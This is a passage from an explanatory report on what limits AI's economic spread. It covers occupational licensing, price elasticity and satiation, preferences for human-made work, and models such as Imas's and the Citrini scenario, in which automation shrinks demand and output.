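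There is little sign that public unease has reduced AI purchases, since most firms in the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues already used AI. Its effect on elections is less clear. Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide the November midterm elections outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature. The clearest change has been in state laws, though public opinion was only one cause, since professional groups also lobby for rules that protect their members' work.

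Lawsuits have had little time to slow AI deployment. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. A win would have a far larger effect than any rule above, but suits this broad rarely succeed. More likely, companies will add restrictions to avoid being sued, making some uses harder without banning them.

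AI companies also hold back their own products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay should matter even less for deployment, since most firms don't yet make full use of the models already on sale. A long pause in releases would matter more to customers whose tasks are slightly too hard for current models.

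### How much of the economy the rules cover

Licensing is the widest of these restrictions. In a 2008 survey by the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, 29% of American workers said they needed a government license for their job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks different questions, puts the share at a little over a fifth. Neither figure measures the share of work closed to AI, because many licensed workers, such as electricians and hairdressers, do physical jobs that chatbots cannot do anyway. Others, such as accountants, may use AI freely as long as they sign the result.

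Nobody seems to have made a sound estimate of the share of output for which the law requires a person. Health care, where such rules are most common, is about 18% of American GDP, but that figure includes drugs, buildings and billing. A fifth of the workforce is best read as an upper limit on what licensing could close to AI, and the true share is probably much smaller.

### Whether the rules will last

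Licensing rules and the custom of having human judges, jurors and legislators keep people involved whether or not they do the work better than AI. Phil Trammell told Patel that these arrangements seem "transitional", because people have reorganized their politics many times and more efficient systems tend to out-compete the rest. In the same conversation, Alex Imas pointed out that a law firm's clients pay partly for somebody who stands behind the work and whom they can fire. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), which compares forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, lists protection for licensed professionals among the obstacles that even the most alarmed forecasters accept, at least for the near future.

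Utah's experience supports Trammell. The state waived its rules over the objections of its own medical board, and within months Doctronic was in talks to move into Arizona and Wyoming. But over roughly the same period, the number of states that ban AI therapy rose from zero to seven, which supports Imas. The longer history of licensing does too. Fewer than 5% of American workers needed a license in the early 1950s, and that share has since grown at least fourfold, even though states were free to compete by dropping the requirement.

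Strict rules come under more pressure when customers or income can move to places with looser ones. Cargo can go to another port and a data center to another county, so people in a strict place soon notice the lost business. A patient in Illinois cannot get licensed therapy from an AI by buying it from a company in Utah, because the Illinois law applies to services offered to the public in the state. To change that law, voters would have to see that care was cheaper elsewhere and then outvote the people whose incomes depend on it. Governments rarely copy each other quickly for the sake of growth. Mississippi, for example, has not adopted Massachusetts's laws, although output per person in Massachusetts has been far higher for generations.

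Large savings would make the rules loosen faster. If AI cut the price of a routine consultation from $150 to $5, a patient who paid cash would notice at once, while one whose insurer paid might not. So the rules are most likely to loosen first for cheap, frequent services that people pay for themselves, such as the acne prescriptions in Utah.

Someone will probably still have to be responsible, but that may not always have to be a person. One option in Utah's slides is to license an AI system much as the state licenses a physician, with federal evaluation in place of medical school, a supervised "digital residency", and continuing enforcement. If the company behind the system held the license and carried enough insurance, an injured patient would have someone to sue. That would answer the argument about responsibility, and professionals would have to defend the rules as a way to protect either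 patients or their own incomes.

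## How much people will buy when AI makes things cheaper

A firm that is legally allowed to use AI and has reorganized around it still has to sell what it produces. How much more people buy when prices fall depends on the product. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return by 90%, people won't file more returns, so accountants will soon run out of returns for it to prepare. But a studio that can make games at a tenth of the old cost may find buyers for many more games. Whether households together earn enough to buy what the whole economy can make is a separate question.

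### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If it stays constant over a large fall in price, then

new quantity / old quantity = (old price / new price)^elasticity

new spending / old spending = (old price / new price)^(elasticity − 1)

When the price falls by 90%, the old price is ten times the new one, so spending changes by a factor of 10^(elasticity − 1). In the table, quantity and spending both start at 1.

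| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

Customers buy more in every row, so a lower price increases output even when demand is weak. Revenue, however, can rise or fall. At an elasticity of 0.5, an AI company that cut its prices tenfold would sell about three times as much but take in about a third of its previous revenue, leaving little to spend on more chips. At an elasticity of 1.5, its revenue would roughly triple, and the increase could fund further growth.

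Demand has to be slightly more elastic to keep hours of human work from falling than to keep revenue from falling. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 60% of a product's cost and does them at a tenth of that cost, while people still do the other 40%. The total cost falls to 46% of its old level, and suppose competition brings the price down by the same proportion. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 3.2 times as much and total hours of human work rise by 28%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.5 times as much and hours fall by 41%. Hours hold steady at an elasticity of about 1.2. Workers do worse if the AI is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it takes over the same tasks but hardly lowers the price.

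AI also has to be a large part of a product's cost before the price of AI matters much to the final customer. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. The rest of the price pays for trucks, packaging and shops. If corn became free, the bag would cost $3.90, and even at an elasticity of 1.5, people would buy less than 4% more chips.

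### Cloth, steel, cars and light

Elasticities do not stay constant. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) uses up to two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, and finds that demand was highly elastic at first and later reached satiation, the point at which people want no more of a good however cheap it gets. Over the nineteenth century, machines cut the labor needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth by about 98%, yet the number of weavers grew. Employment collapsed much later. American mills had over 300,000 production workers making broadwoven textiles in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and the number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen points out that these industries spent more decades adding jobs than losing them.

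Bessen's explanation is that people differ in how much they will pay. Suppose 5 people in 100 buy a good at $10 and 40 buy it at $5. Halving the price multiplies sales by eight, an elasticity of 3. If 95 people buy it at $1 and 98 at 50 cents, halving the price adds only 3% to sales, an elasticity under 0.05. A good moves from the first situation to the second as it gets cheaper. Whether AI adds or removes jobs in an industry therefore depends on how many potential buyers can already afford what it sells. Basic bookkeeping is probably near the end of this path and custom software nearer the start, though no one has measured where either falls.

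The price of lighting fell further than any of these. According to *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*, an article from *The Economist* reposted by The Living Library, William Nordhaus calculated that a Babylonian lamp burning sesame oil gave about 0.06 lumens per watt. A modern light-emitting diode gives up to 110, about 1,800 times as much. New Savanna (2025) directed readers to June 2025 posts on AI by the economist Luis Garicano, who uses lighting as an example of satiation. He argues that once people have all the light they want, making it even cheaper adds little to the economy.

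Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2006 that light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while the average person used about 6,500 times as much of it. Spending per person therefore rose at most 2.2-fold. Income per person rose fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of what it had been. In a later paper, Fouquet and Pearson estimated that the price elasticity of demand for light peaked at about 1.7 in the nineteenth century and has since fallen to roughly 0.5.

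Lighting spread enormously while its share of spending shrank, and computers have followed a similar course. AI Frontiers notes that American business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP, though hardly any office could work without them. A technology can keep spreading while its share of spending falls, and the falling share doesn't by itself slow the spread. Use stops growing when people have no further purpose for the technology at any price, or when its makers earn too little to keep expanding supply.

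Consumers already pay far less for AI than it seems to be worth to them. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users would want $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month, or about $97 billion in total for 2024. The main suppliers took in about $7 billion from these products in the United States that year. However, someone who wants $98 to give up a service might not pay $98 to get it. Better products may not close the gap quickly. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, had 117 people rate answers from four unnamed models and then bid for access to them. They had clear preferences in style, but their ratings of a model's writing were not significantly related to their bids. The sample was small, and nobody's job depended on the answers.

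### New goods against satiation

Lighting is a single service, but a general-purpose technology can be put to new uses. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this optimistic case in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that capable models could be much cheaper to run. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Microsoft sells computing, so Nadella had a commercial reason to hope that cheaper AI would increase demand for it. The paradox holds only when the elasticity of demand is above 1, which is not the case for goods such as insulin.

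A more careful argument comes from Phil Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell first sets out the case for satiation as strongly as possible. Let K be the machine-made goods a person consumes and L the services that the person wants from a human being, such as live music. The person's benefit is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to a person's satisfaction, and services performed by human musicians can add at most 1. People therefore care far more about goods. Prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10 × e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services, where K and L are the quantities of each. With L fixed at 1, goods take 91% of spending when K is 1, 48% when K is 5 and about 1% when K is 10. By then another unit of goods is worth almost nothing, so nearly all the money goes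 to musicians.

Trammell thinks this forecast is wrong because it assumes no new kinds of goods will be invented. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero because people invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. If the ten units of K in the formula were one unit each of ten equally useful kinds of good, machine-made goods would take 99% of spending instead of 1%.

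Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks, even though the company could limit its supply to the most profitable amount. Oil's share of GDP rose as production grew a thousandfold, because oil went from lighting lamps to powering cars and jets and making plastics. Water, by contrast, takes a smaller share where it is plentiful, since cheap water has not led to many new uses.

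Some demand may never be satisfied because buyers want to have more than their rivals. A company that doubles its spending on cybersecurity gains little if attackers also double their spending, so both keep buying. Trammell puts legal services, marketing and weapons in this category. Such competition could absorb a great deal of AI work without making anyone much better off. Even this demand may have a limit. For example, once both sides of a lawsuit have bought enough research, the evidence decides the case and more research is useless.

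Rents for AI chips are the best current evidence for Trammell's view. For decades, the price of computing fell about as fast as its supply grew. Trammell described this to Patel as a world where "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". But Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years before, despite better chips and a far larger supply of computing. Better models had made an hour on the same chip worth more. This shows that demand grew at least as fast as supply, but it is not enough to estimate the elasticity, because the price did not fall and customers' software changed and improved over the period. Some of the demand comes from AI companies spending investors' money, so it may not last if their own customers buy less than they expect.

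New goods take time to invent, and people take time to learn to want them. Patel raised this problem for software, where firms could lay off programmers long before anyone had found a use for a million times more code. For this reason, demand is usually more elastic in the long run than in the short run. Developers released many more apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise, which hints at how demand responds in the short run. Satiation may therefore hold AI back in one industry after another for some years at a time, with the limit shifting as new products arrive. If AI also speeds up invention, as Trammell expects, those pauses would be shorter.

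### Measured and assumed elasticities

Arguments about AI and jobs often depend on an assumed elasticity of demand, and the best estimates of elasticity are for old goods. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that economists do not have data on consumers' demand elasticities and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect them.

| Demand for | Elasticity | Where the figure comes from |
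|---|---|---|
| Cloth, steel and cars | High at first, near zero later | Fitted to long series of American data |
| Light in Britain | About 1.7 at its peak, about 0.5 recently | Estimated from historical prices and use |
| Software | Often said to be above 1 | Inferred from hiring of programmers |
| Computing for AI | 0.2 to 1.2 | Assumed in projections of electricity use |
| Care and teaching by a person | Unknown | No measurement against a good machine |

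The range of elasticities for computing is wide enough to support opposite forecasts. If the price of computing fell tenfold, spending would drop to 0.16 of its old level at an elasticity of 0.2 but rise to 1.6 times that level at 1.2. The evidence for the software figure is weak too. Hiring of senior programmers has held up, as Imas observed, but firms hire programmers for many reasons, including to build AI products, so their number is weak evidence of how customers respond to price.

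Falling demand for freelancers is easy to misread as falling demand for what they produce. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) describes a study of more than three million job postings on a freelancing platform. Within months of ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance translation into Western European languages had fallen about 30%, and demand for the most standard writing, such as "About Us" pages, had halved. Experienced and expensive freelancers lost at least as much as the others. But the number of translated pages may well have risen, since anyone could now get one free, and a platform for hiring people would not record those pages.

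### Whether buyers pay more for human work

Some customers may want a person to do the work even if a machine does it as well. This preference would keep AI out of certain tasks for as long as it lasted, so it matters more for deployment than a low share of spending does. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested for it by selling physical art prints. They told participants how much AI had been involved in making a print, then had them bid real money for it. They told some participants that only one copy existed and others that there were many (500 in the version Imas described to Patel).

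In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger claim than the written result. Imas thinks people assume that anything made with AI can be reproduced, whatever they hear about the number of copies. In related work by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it.

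The print experiment is good evidence about objects that people want partly because others can't own them. Few purchases are like that; people don't value tax preparation for its exclusivity, for example.

An experiment with computer games found the opposite. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 296 people designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent, then bid on one another's games. They could bid up to a dollar to play a game for a minute instead of the plain version it started from, and a randomly drawn price determined whether they paid. Another AI model also designed games by writing a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, without being able to try out or revise the result. Bids averaged 37 cents for the games people designed and 47 cents for those the AI designed alone. In a later round, games designed by 180 professionals in creative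 jobs also drew lower bids than the AI's.

Buyers who knew which games were human-made didn't pay more for them. Buyers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, and chance could easily produce that 0.8-cent difference. Most buyers who had read the label remembered it correctly. The human designers had expected buyers to pay more for their games than for the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17. Each game lasted about a minute and cost well under a dollar, so the result probably applies more to stock images and phone games than to a novel by a writer whom readers follow.

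People's opinions of AI's work are a poor guide to what they will pay for it. In studies that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews, participants rated the same painting as less beautiful and less valuable when researchers labelled it as AI-made. Listeners likewise preferred AI-generated music until they learned that AI had made it, according to ProMarket's *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (2026). But Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to give up part of their pay to finish reading a short story. Those who believed that AI had written it found it less authentic but paid just as much, although 40% had said they would pay less for an AI-written work, as Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports.

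Buyers in a real market have behaved like the game players. Goldberg and Lam studied an online platform with nearly 500 million images and videos, according to Stanford's business school. Once AI-generated images appeared, buyers chose them over human-made ones, and Goldberg and Lam concluded that the AI images would probably crowd out other producers. Most of these buyers need a picture for an article or a pamphlet and have little reason to care who made it.

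### The relational sector

Imas expects many people to stay employed because customers will prefer some goods and services to be provided by humans. This "relational sector" covers work whose value depends partly on a person doing it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. As automated goods get cheaper, Imas expects people to spend more of the income they have left over on this sector. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical movement of spending and work between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

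Imas opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. The example is informative because the machines had been available for years. But it is one company's account of its own strategy, and a café that sells a place to sit is among the businesses most likely to need staff whom customers like.

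Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people today reveals little about a richer future. In every age, the rich have spent more than the poor on services performed by people, yet as whole societies grew richer, they spent the extra money on new machine-made goods. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in those industries less than 0.6%. Trammell adds that services performed by people take time as well as money. Someone who likes riding alone in a driverless car would turn down a ride with a driver even if it were free, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening at a mediocre play.

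Imas replies that performers are the wrong example, because care, education and hospitality are far larger, and that today's rich already choose from an economy full of automated goods. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in the relational categories, which is best taken as an upper limit. Parents pay for a human teacher and patients for a human nurse partly because no machine has been able to do the whole job, and present spending can't show how many would still pay for a human if a machine could do it. Imas proposes offering people the same service with and without a human in one task and measuring the difference in what they will pay. Nobody has yet done this for a hospital or a school, so the size of the relational sector is still a guess.

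Even in jobs where customers prefer a person, AI could do a lot of the work. Much of a doctor's week goes to insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and patients mostly want a human for the conversation. Suppose the conversations take 30% of the week and AI does everything else at almost no cost. AI would then do 70% of the old work, doctors would still receive nearly all the fees, and each doctor could see 3.3 times as many patients. If patients did not want that many visits, some doctors would lose their jobs even though every patient insisted on a human doctor.

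## When automation cuts the wages that pay for its output

If AI takes over most paid work, firms could end up with few customers. Martin Ford argued this in *The Lights in the Tunnel* and *Rise of the Robots*, as did the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in *Who Owns the Future?* Ford wrote that the people who depend on jobs "are the same individuals who buy the products produced", and concluded that an economy built on mass markets must decline once automation goes far enough.

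Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the worry with a story suggested by Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who provide the nets and ladders. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts, while each owner wants only ten of each a day. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishing crews move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. Then somebody invents a coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn and spend nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

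So far, displaced workers have been able to find other work, as the fishing crews did. Phil Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still do much of the work earlier in the supply chain. In American computers and electronics, about half the value still goes to labor, counting the whole chain. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that somebody has to make the coconut harvester. Wages could disappear from the island only if machines did that work too.

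### The Citrini scenario

The best-known recent version is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research published with Alap Shah in February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, compared with about 4.3% when the essay appeared. The S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, and the labor share has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

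In Citrini Research's scenario, the decline starts when firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, weak sales lead firms to invest less, which would slow AI purchases. Citrini argues that AI replaces payroll, so a firm can buy more of it while cutting its total budget. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. How firms would respond to falling sales depends largely on competition between them.

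The losses then spread to people whose jobs AI has not taken. A product manager who earned $180,000 makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and many others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Well-paid people who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in official figures. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt the $13 trillion of home mortgages, which banks made assuming borrowers would keep their incomes.

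The memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary consumer spending by 3 to 4%, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that white-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending. If 2% of them stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%, assuming they had spent as much as their colleagues. The rest of the fall would have to come from people who still had jobs but were saving more out of fear, or from workers in other sectors whose pay had dropped. This is possible, since the memo describes both, but these two effects would have to account for at least half of the initial fall in spending.

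Shares in many of the companies named in the essay fell after it appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, doubted that investors had learned anything from it. DoorDash fell too, although its delivery app was already easy to clone and its profits come from having arrived first and built a large network. Smith thought frightened traders had sold the same shares at once. The fall in prices is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is likely.

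### A model in which output falls

Citrini Research did not use an explicit economic model. Imas built one to find out what would have to be true for AI to shrink the economy. It has two groups, workers and owners. Households buy a baseline amount that does not depend on their current income, plus a part of that income set by their marginal propensity to consume, which Imas puts at 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. If s is the labor share, the average propensity, weighted by income, is

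0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7 × s

Firms produce only what customers buy and leave the rest of their machines idle. Imas also leaves out investment at first, so consumption is the only spending:

output = baseline + average propensity × output

which gives

output = baseline / (1 − average propensity)

Before AI, the labor share is 0.60, the baseline is 38 and the average propensity is 0.62, so output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 0.05 and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise the baseline only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The lower labor share reduces the average propensity to 0.235, so output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

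The fall happens in rounds. If firms kept producing 100, households would buy the baseline of 40 plus 23.5% of their income, or 63.5. Firms would cut production to match, which would lower incomes, and households would then buy only 55, then 53, until production and spending met at about 52. By then AI would be doing nearly all the work, and the economy would be producing about half as much as before, although it could produce more than before.

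The result depends heavily on how much the baseline grows. Let g be its growth factor, so that the new baseline is 38 × g. The new output is then 38 × g / (0.8 − 0.7 × s). It stays at 100 or above as long as 0.38 × g is at least 0.8 − 0.7 × s. Solving for s gives the labor share below which output falls:

break-even labor share = (0.8 − 0.38 × g) / 0.7

| Growth factor of the baseline | Break-even labor share (%) | Output if the labor share falls to 5% |
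|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60 | 50 |
| 1.05 (Imas's example) | 57 | 52 |
| 1.25 | 46 | 62 |
| 1.50 | 33 | 75 |
| 2.00 | 6 | 99 |
| 2.11 | 0 | 105 |

If g exceeds about 2.1, the break-even labor share is negative, so output cannot fall even if nobody earns a wage. With the small growth in Imas's example, however, output falls once the labor share drops from 60% to below 57%. Imas's claim that the labor share would have to collapse by a lot for output to fall therefore holds only if cheaper goods raise baseline spending substantially. Nobody has measured g, but it would be larger if AI led to new products that people wanted than if it only made familiar ones cheaper.

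If the labor share falls from 56% to 46%, as in the Citrini scenario, output drops by about 15% under the same formula, assuming Imas's propensities and an unchanged baseline. A baseline 17% higher would prevent the drop. So in this model, a much smaller decline in wages than the one in Imas's example could cause a severe recession, unless prices also fell substantially.

The risk is therefore greatest when AI is just cheap enough to replace people but not cheap enough to lower prices much. Patel raised this case with Trammell and Imas, citing Molly Kinder's "messy middle," in which many people lose good jobs while the economy gains little. Trammell thought this was possible but the window for it narrow, because AI able to replace so many professions would probably also make the economy grow fast. That is a reasonable guess about the long run, but it is less reassuring about the first few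 years, when chips are scarce and AI companies may charge nearly as much as the replaced workers were paid.

In the formula, s matters only because workers spend more of their income than owners do, so income from another source would have the same effect if it went to the same people. Imas proposes a public investment fund with shares that nobody may sell. It would pay dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. In the example, workers would need about 57% of national income to keep output at 100. Wages would provide 5%, so dividends and other transfers would have to provide 52%, far more than any existing fund pays.

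### Where the savings go

In the static model, the money that owners do not spend disappears, a serious weakness that Imas acknowledges. If output stayed at 100 after the labor share collapsed, households would want to save 36.5 of it. In a real economy, owners would put that money into banks, bonds and shares, and some of it would pay for new factories and machines. If people wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest, interest rates would fall until borrowing rose enough to use up the savings. Spending on construction and equipment would then replace the lost consumer spending.

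Imas therefore extends the model by adding investment and a floor on interest rates. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. A large rise in saving lowers it. If it falls below the lowest rate that lenders and central banks can reach, actual rates cannot follow, so investment stays too low and output falls. Central banks face such a limit near zero, known as the zero lower bound.

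In the extended example, output again starts at 100, of which firms invest 15. After the labor share collapses, they would have to invest more than 50 to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic without many more profitable projects and estimates that output would fall to about 37. These figures are consistent with a baseline of 23 and firms that always invest 15% of output, since 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. Investment makes the fall worse here because firms with fewer customers buy fewer machines.

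The faster the economy could grow, the more realistic the required investment is. Imas assumes that firms own capital worth three years of output. If 5% of it wears out each year, replacing it takes 15% of output, which is all the investment a stationary economy needs. To spend 53.5% of output on replacement alone, firms would have to own almost 11 years' worth of capital, which is hard to imagine. But an economy growing by 13% a year would need to invest about 54% of its output just to keep its capital at three years' worth. The savings that cause a collapse in a stationary economy would therefore be about what an economy growing that fast needs.

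Patel's objection relies on this kind of growth. Patel argued that it would be "crazy" for people who owned advanced AI not to want more data centers and chip plants to run it on. Trammell had made a similar objection to Imas after reading the essay, saying that the conditions for contraction were very implausible. Imas replied that the essay was meant to show this. Output shrinks only if the people who receive the income reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and their savings do not become investment.

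The behavior of very rich people supports the objection. Patel noted that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta shares, and that Zuckerberg would rather have the company build data centers than pay him money to consume. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so they will tend to own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas countered that if returns on capital fell, rich people would have less reason to invest and would consume more. Either investment or consumption would keep spending up, but spending could fall if owners expected poor returns and held safe assets instead, as frightened investors do in a financial crisis.

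Imas concludes that AI will "probably not" make the economy shrink. One reason is that people would keep many jobs that require physical presence, trust or a legally responsible person, so the labor share would fall more slowly. People have also kept finding new things to want, and savings would pay for some of them. Finally, voters would demand transfers or shorter working weeks before output fell far. Imas still expects weak demand to push AI-driven growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

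The political argument is stronger for a sudden collapse than for a slow decline. Imas told Patel that a rapid rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would become a national emergency, and that governments had shown in the pandemic how fast they could spend. If people instead moved one by one into worse-paid jobs, as many telephone operators did, there might never be a crisis that forced governments to respond.

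### Replies to Citrini

Smith argued that without an explicit model, nobody can tell why the economy in the Citrini memo crashes. He thought AI could cause a crash in two "vaguely plausible" ways, but that neither was very likely and governments would know how to respond. The sharpest reply came two days after the memo, in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a report by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities.

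Flight's main point is that every dollar of output counted in GDP is also a dollar of consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so if AI raises output, at least one of these must rise too. "Ghost GDP", the memo's phrase for output that never reaches ordinary people, therefore cannot mean output that nobody buys. But this accounting rule does not prevent a recession. In Imas's model, spending always equals output, and both fall by half. The memo's scenario is also consistent with the rule, since output rises while companies build data centers and falls only later. The rule does imply that output contracts only once investment stops making up for lost consumption. The memo does not explain this point well, since spending on data centers is still booming in 2028.

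Flight also objected that profits do not vanish. Owners spend, invest or pay tax on them. In the memo's own example, the company's staff lose $30 million in pay, and at Imas's propensity of 0.9 they spend $27 million less. Suppose the AI supplier spends all of the extra $15 million it receives on chips, power and its own staff. The company keeps the other $15 million as profit, of which its owners spend $3 million. Total spending falls by $9 million if they leave the remaining $12 million idle, but rises by $3 million if they invest it.

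The memo describes a loop with nothing to slow it, but Flight pointed out that rising computing prices would. Suppose a person earns $60 an hour for work that an AI agent can do for $20 an hour in computing costs. If so many firms switch to agents that the price of computing quadruples, the agent costs $80 an hour and the person keeps the job. Falling wages would strengthen this effect, since a person who would accept $40 is harder to undercut. The effect weakens as suppliers build more chips and find ways to run models more cheaply. The memo assumes that this happens quickly, with the cost of a coding agent falling almost to the price of its electricity.

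Flight argued that a lasting slump would require adoption to speed up markedly, AI to replace nearly all labor, governments to do nothing, investment to absorb almost none of the savings, and computing to expand without limit. These conditions overstate what a recession requires. In Imas's static model, a ten-point fall in the labor share is enough to cause one, and many recessions have happened without anything like full automation. The conditions fit a permanent decline better than the two-year crisis in the memo.

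Flight's evidence from early 2026 was that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and daily use of AI at work was stable. The figure for daily use may miss part of the change. Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) points out that a few new firms that use AI heavily could take a large share of sales while most workers elsewhere hardly use it.

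Wages can evidently lag behind output for decades, which gives some support to the first half of the Citrini story. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period in Britain's Industrial Revolution when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Allen thinks that the United States and Britain have been in another since the early 1970s. But British output kept growing throughout the first pause, so it is a precedent for unequal growth, not for a collapse in demand. Economists also disagree about whether the American labor share has fallen in recent decades. The Citrini memo reports a fall from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, whereas Imas told Patel about research that finds no fall when the accounting is kept consistent.

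### When lower wages mean less capital

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, shows how automation could shrink an economy that has no trouble selling its output. In the model, as Imas summarizes it, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. Some workers can write software, while the rest can only provide personal services, which the model calls "prayers". Machines and software produce everything else, called "corn".

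When software begins to last longer, firms at first want more programmers because their work keeps its value, and wages and savings rise. But old programs then compete with new ones. Once a chess program beats every human player, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into personal services, where they push down everyone's pay. Young people who earn less also save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with. That lowers wages and savings again.

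In one simulation, young people save a small part of their wages (a saving propensity of 0.2), and the durability of software rises from 0 to 0.7. National income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages end up 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower. When the saving propensity is 0.85, the same change in software leaves people permanently better off. People who are already old gain in either case because they own the capital during the boom.

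*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when saving is low and when people readily accept automated goods in place of other goods. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots leave people worse off but large ones leave them better off, because a large enough gain in productivity outweighs the loss of savings. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that automation lowers low-skilled workers' income, total consumption and the capital stock when the gains go mostly to owners and skilled workers, but increases output, consumption and capital when it mainly raises productivity. This model compares economies that have fully settled, so it does not show how long the losses would take to appear.

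Imas's model economy has more savings than firms can use, while Benzell's has too few. Interest rates could help distinguish the two, although many other things move them. Rates would rise in Benzell's model because scarce capital earns a high return, whereas in Imas's they fall to their lower bound. The Citrini memo, in which the yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2%, fits Imas's model. Imas's economy needs more spending and Benzell's needs more saving, and Imas argues that spreading the ownership of capital could help with both, by giving families income to spend and assets that stay invested.

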